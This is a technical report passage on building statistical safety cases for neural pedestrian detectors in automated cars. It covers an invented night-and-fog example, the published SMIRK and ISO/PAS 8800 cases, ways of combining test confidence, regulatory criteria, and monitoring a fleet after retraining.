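The following invented fragment of a safety case centres on the previous section's criterion for pedestrians at night. The car drives at up to 60 km/h and needs 30 metres to stop. Its ODD includes fog with a visibility of at least 150 metres, but the team has recorded too few pedestrians in fog to test the detector on them.

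- Goal: at night, the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop, in at least 99% of encounters.
- Strategy: argue separately for nights without fog and nights with fog.
- First sub-goal: on nights without fog, fewer than 1% of first detections come closer than 30 metres, in each of the nine combinations of weather and road curvature. The criterion allows two late detections in 628 real encounters per combination.
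- Second sub-goal: the same limit holds in fog. The criterion allows two late detections in 628 encounters to which the team has added simulated fog.
- Assumptions: the list of conditions is complete, the labels are correct, the simulated fog resembles real fog, and the car runs the network that the team tested.

The detector passes. It is late in 7 of the 5,652 encounters without fog, with at most two late encounters in any combination, and in 2 of the 628 encounters with simulated fog.

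Each assumption is open to an objection that would defeat the argument even when every number is correct. Chen and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that calls such objections defeaters. The team writes the defeaters into the diagram and must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

All the test drives took place between May and October, so no pedestrian stood in front of a snow-covered verge, and the list of conditions doesn't include one. More sampling from the same drives cannot reveal this gap. The team can draw 299 night encounters at random from a full year of fleet recordings and check whether each one fits a listed condition. If they all do, the zero-failure rule limits the share of encounters in unlisted conditions to 1% at 95% confidence. That may not be enough, because a detector that always fails in such conditions could then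 be late in almost 2% of all encounters. If snow turns up, the team has to test it as a separate condition or remove it from the ODD.

**A mislabelled test set.** If annotators searched the camera images for pedestrians, they may have overlooked the same dark figures as the network, and those encounters would be missing from the test. Lidar recordings offer an independent way to find them. Errors in distance matter most near the limit. If a combination already has two late detections, correcting one distance from 31 to 29 metres turns a pass into a failure. A second person should remeasure every first detection between about 27 and 33 metres, as well as a random sample of the rest.

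Simulated fog may not affect detection in the same way as real fog. To check, the team can record 60 encounters in real fog, measure the visibility, and compare the detection distances with those in simulated fog of the same density. Sixty encounters without a late detection would support only the claim that detection is late in fewer than 5% of encounters, but they are enough to reveal a badly wrong simulation. If the median detection distance is 55 metres in simulated fog and 35 in real fog, the simulated results no longer support the second sub-goal. The car then has to stay out of fog until the team has recorded enough encounters in real fog to support it.

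The network may have changed since the test, so the test report should include a checksum of the weights, a short code computed from the file that changes if any weight does. An assessor can compare it with the checksum of the file in the car. The checksum does not cover the surrounding software, so the team should also run a fixed set of images on the car's computer and compare the outputs with those from the test. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, the test results no longer apply.

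### Numerical thresholds in published cases

Few companies publish a safety case, but a research group has released a complete one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York that requires 34 items of evidence, from data requirements to test logs. The ODD covers only a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

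When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then acts as a filter. It rejects images unlike the training data, and the car does not brake for a rejected image. The table shows the results of the independent verification:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
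| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false alarms, but with the filter it meets every requirement. The filter removed 307 false alarms but caused 2,762 additional misses, or about nine missed pedestrians for each false alarm removed. Borg and colleagues favour fewer false alarms because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can hardly counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. This reasoning would be wrong for a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

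The additional misses are also very unevenly distributed. All 2,762 occur within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involve male pedestrians. The only man in the verification data is a construction worker. The data contains the same simulated walks for each figure, so he should appear in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. The system therefore misses him in roughly 9% of those images, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and show that the requirements hold for them, but the system misses fewer than 1% of the children near the car.

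The system misses partly hidden pedestrians even more often, failing to detect 226 of 1,031, or 22%. The data requirements include such images, but the robustness requirements cover only pose, size and appearance, so no limit applies to this group.

The paper gives two different limits for five-frame sequences. The requirement is that 99% of sequences must be good, which allows 1% to fail, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The observed failure rate of 2.3% meets only the 3% limit. An assessor who finds such a difference should ask which limit came first and why it changed.

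Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked for their system, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of injuries. For the complete system, the evidence is 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 25 slightly varied repeats. The car braked in all 50, though it did not avoid every collision. Fifty independent successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 6%, but these scenarios are neither independent nor drawn at random from real traffic.

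In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by BSI, Hawkins (2025) of the University of York derives requirements for a stop-sign detector from an analysis of the vehicle. The analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which he does not state. He uses the frame rate, the braking distance and the car's decision logic to derive a requirement that the detector recognise the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. He then translates this and two other requirements, on false detections and on position, into a single minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 for the network.

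That translation can fail. For example, a detector that finds 90% of the signs without any false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the limit for the network but violates the 95% requirement that the limit is supposed to ensure. Hawkins states that the team must justify the limit against the original requirements, but does not do so for the detection rate. Separate limits for misses, false alarms and position errors would avoid the problem.

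Hawkins's robustness requirement applies the same limit to every listed level of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage, a total of 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. For fog, the aim is for the detector to do no worse than a competent human driver. The evidence is that the chosen network keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a simulated haze strength of 0.5. Nothing connects this haze strength to a visibility in metres or to what a driver can see, so the result does not yet support the claim that the detector meets this aim. Hawkins presents one pass through a process he expects teams to repeat, and suggests that one outcome could be to restrict the car to a certain level of fog.

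### From component metrics to vehicle risk

Researchers disagree about whether such results can support a numerical estimate of the vehicle's risk. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that the safety case for a learned component needs statistical claims about its remaining failure rate. His model traces a failure back to its causes. For example, a gap in the training data leaves a weakness in the network, a certain input triggers an error, and the error becomes dangerous if later checks in the car do not catch it.

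He divides the evidence into four categories: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests of specific weaknesses such as poor robustness, safeguards during driving, and improvements to the design. Most of the metrics in this report belong to the second category. In simplified form, he combines them as follows:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and E₂ ≥ VT₂ and …) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

Each E is the result of one metric, and each VT is the target for that result. λ is the failure rate of the component, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that it works. The arrow marks an inference, not a logical proof. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible, and he asks for a clear correlation between each metric and dangerous failures. The studies of neuron coverage described earlier looked for a similar link between coverage and robustness and mostly did not find one. Burton leaves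 all the targets as parameters and concedes that any measured failure rate is an approximation, because nobody knows exactly how often each input occurs on the road.

In work on perception networks cited by Borg and colleagues, Willers and colleagues argue that accuracy metrics cannot determine safety analytically. Chen and colleagues present a framework for a safety argument that uses almost no numbers. They applied it to a system by the British company Wayve, in which one network performs the whole driving task. The framework splits the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe into at least 150 smaller cases, covering people, tools, methods, materials and organisation at each stage of development.

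The evidence in Chen and colleagues' published examples consists mainly of documents and audits. To show that the testing is sound, for instance, they provide the test manager's résumé and a report confirming the manager's qualifications. The examples contain no numerical limit for the network's performance, and the tables list claims and evidence but no defeaters. Such evidence can show that nobody was responsible for the labels, which no metric would show, but not how many people the network misses at night. Chen and colleagues call their qualitative measures "insufficient to support the argument of complex evidence" and plan to add quantitative ones.

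But sensors can fail together, as in the BMW example. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian at night once in 100 hours, and the camera detects 1% of these pedestrians too late, or one in 10,000 hours. If the other sensors also fail in one in 1,000 of these cases, the car fails to brake in time once in 10 million hours. If they fail in one in ten, it fails once in 100,000 hours. The risk is 100 times higher, although the camera's result is the same.

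A component's failure rate can therefore support a quantitative claim about the vehicle only if the team has also measured how often the situation occurs and how often the rest of the car fails in it. Coverage ratios and score drops are not probabilities of failure, so they cannot be used in this calculation. They can give qualitative support to its assumptions, for example that the test data included all listed conditions.

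### Combining results from several tests

In the fragment above, each of the nine combinations of weather and curvature has a confidence of 95%, and the confidence that all nine rates are below 1% is also 95%. The team would make this claim wrongly only if at least one combination had a rate of 1% or more and the detector still passed the test for that combination. The chance of this is at most 5%. Teams are often tempted to multiply the nine confidence figures, but the result, 63%, understates the confidence.

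Multiplying probabilities does more harm when several tests support the same claim. Suppose a team tests the detector on real drives and again in a simulator, and each test has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate detector. If the tests are independent, the chance that such a detector passes both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. But suppose both tests use the same rule for deciding when a detection counts, and this rule has a 1% chance of hiding the failures. The chance of a wrong pass then rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.2%, five times as high. A third test with the same rule would lower it only to 1.0%. If the team knows nothing about the dependence between two tests, it can claim only that the chance of a wrong pass is at most 5%, the same as for a single test.

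Tests of one network usually share images, labels and software, so their results are not independent. Evidence from a different source helps more than another test of the same kind. For example, checking the labels against lidar data would catch a labelling error that all the camera tests share.

When an argument needs several claims to be true at once, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, even if the claims are not independent. For three claims that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the total is at most 15%. However, any percentage assigned to an assumption such as "the list of conditions is complete" is a judgement, and the safety case should label it as one.

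### What regulators ask for

The safety-case approach in the United Nations rules of June 2026 applies to the whole vehicle and its maker. None of the requirements described earlier sets a threshold for a network's data coverage or its score in fog.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 has set type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Its original version requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and gives 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value. This figure, too, applies to the whole vehicle. It can be the starting point for the kind of calculation that BMW's engineers used, but the manufacturer still has to choose the metrics for a perception network and defend that choice to the approval authority.

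### After retraining and on the road

Chen and colleagues treat the safety case as a document that changes with the vehicle. For each modification, they call for an impact assessment, new tests, version control and an updated argument. In a GSN diagram, the team can mark every piece of evidence that depends on the weights. In the fragment above, this includes both test results. It also includes the comparison between simulated and real fog, because flaws in the simulation that did not affect the old network may affect a new one.

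An updated network can fail as often as the old one and still be worse. If each is late in 7 of 5,652 encounters, both pass. But five of the new network's failures may be in encounters that the old one handled well, perhaps all involving children. Engineers should look at each new failure before they accept the update.

Data from the road can contradict the safety case even if the network stays the same. Suppose the case claims that the detector is late in less than 1% of encounters on left-hand bends on rainy nights, based on 1 late detection in 628 test encounters. The fleet then records 7 late detections in 200 such encounters. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing seven or more would be about 0.4%, so the claim is no longer credible. Pooling the data would hide this, because 8 late detections in 828 encounters is 0.97%, just below the limit. The difference between 0.16% in the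 test and 3.5% on the road suggests that the test drives were not representative.

According to Ullrich and colleagues, a team whose observations contradict an assumption can either narrow the scope until the assumption holds again or change the method to meet new assumptions. For the detector, the quick response is to stop automated driving on rainy nights. The slower one is to find out what the test drives lacked, collect that data, retrain the network and repeat the tests. The safety case should state beforehand which result triggers a restriction, such as six late detections in 200 encounters, because a team under pressure to keep its cars running will easily find reasons to wait for more data.

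An absence of reported failures is much weaker evidence. The car cannot log a pedestrian that none of its sensors detected. If the fleet stores only events in which someone braked hard, it will not record most late detections. To count them, the team has to record a random sample of encounters, find the pedestrians by an independent method such as a review of the lidar data, and measure the detection distance the same way as in the original test.
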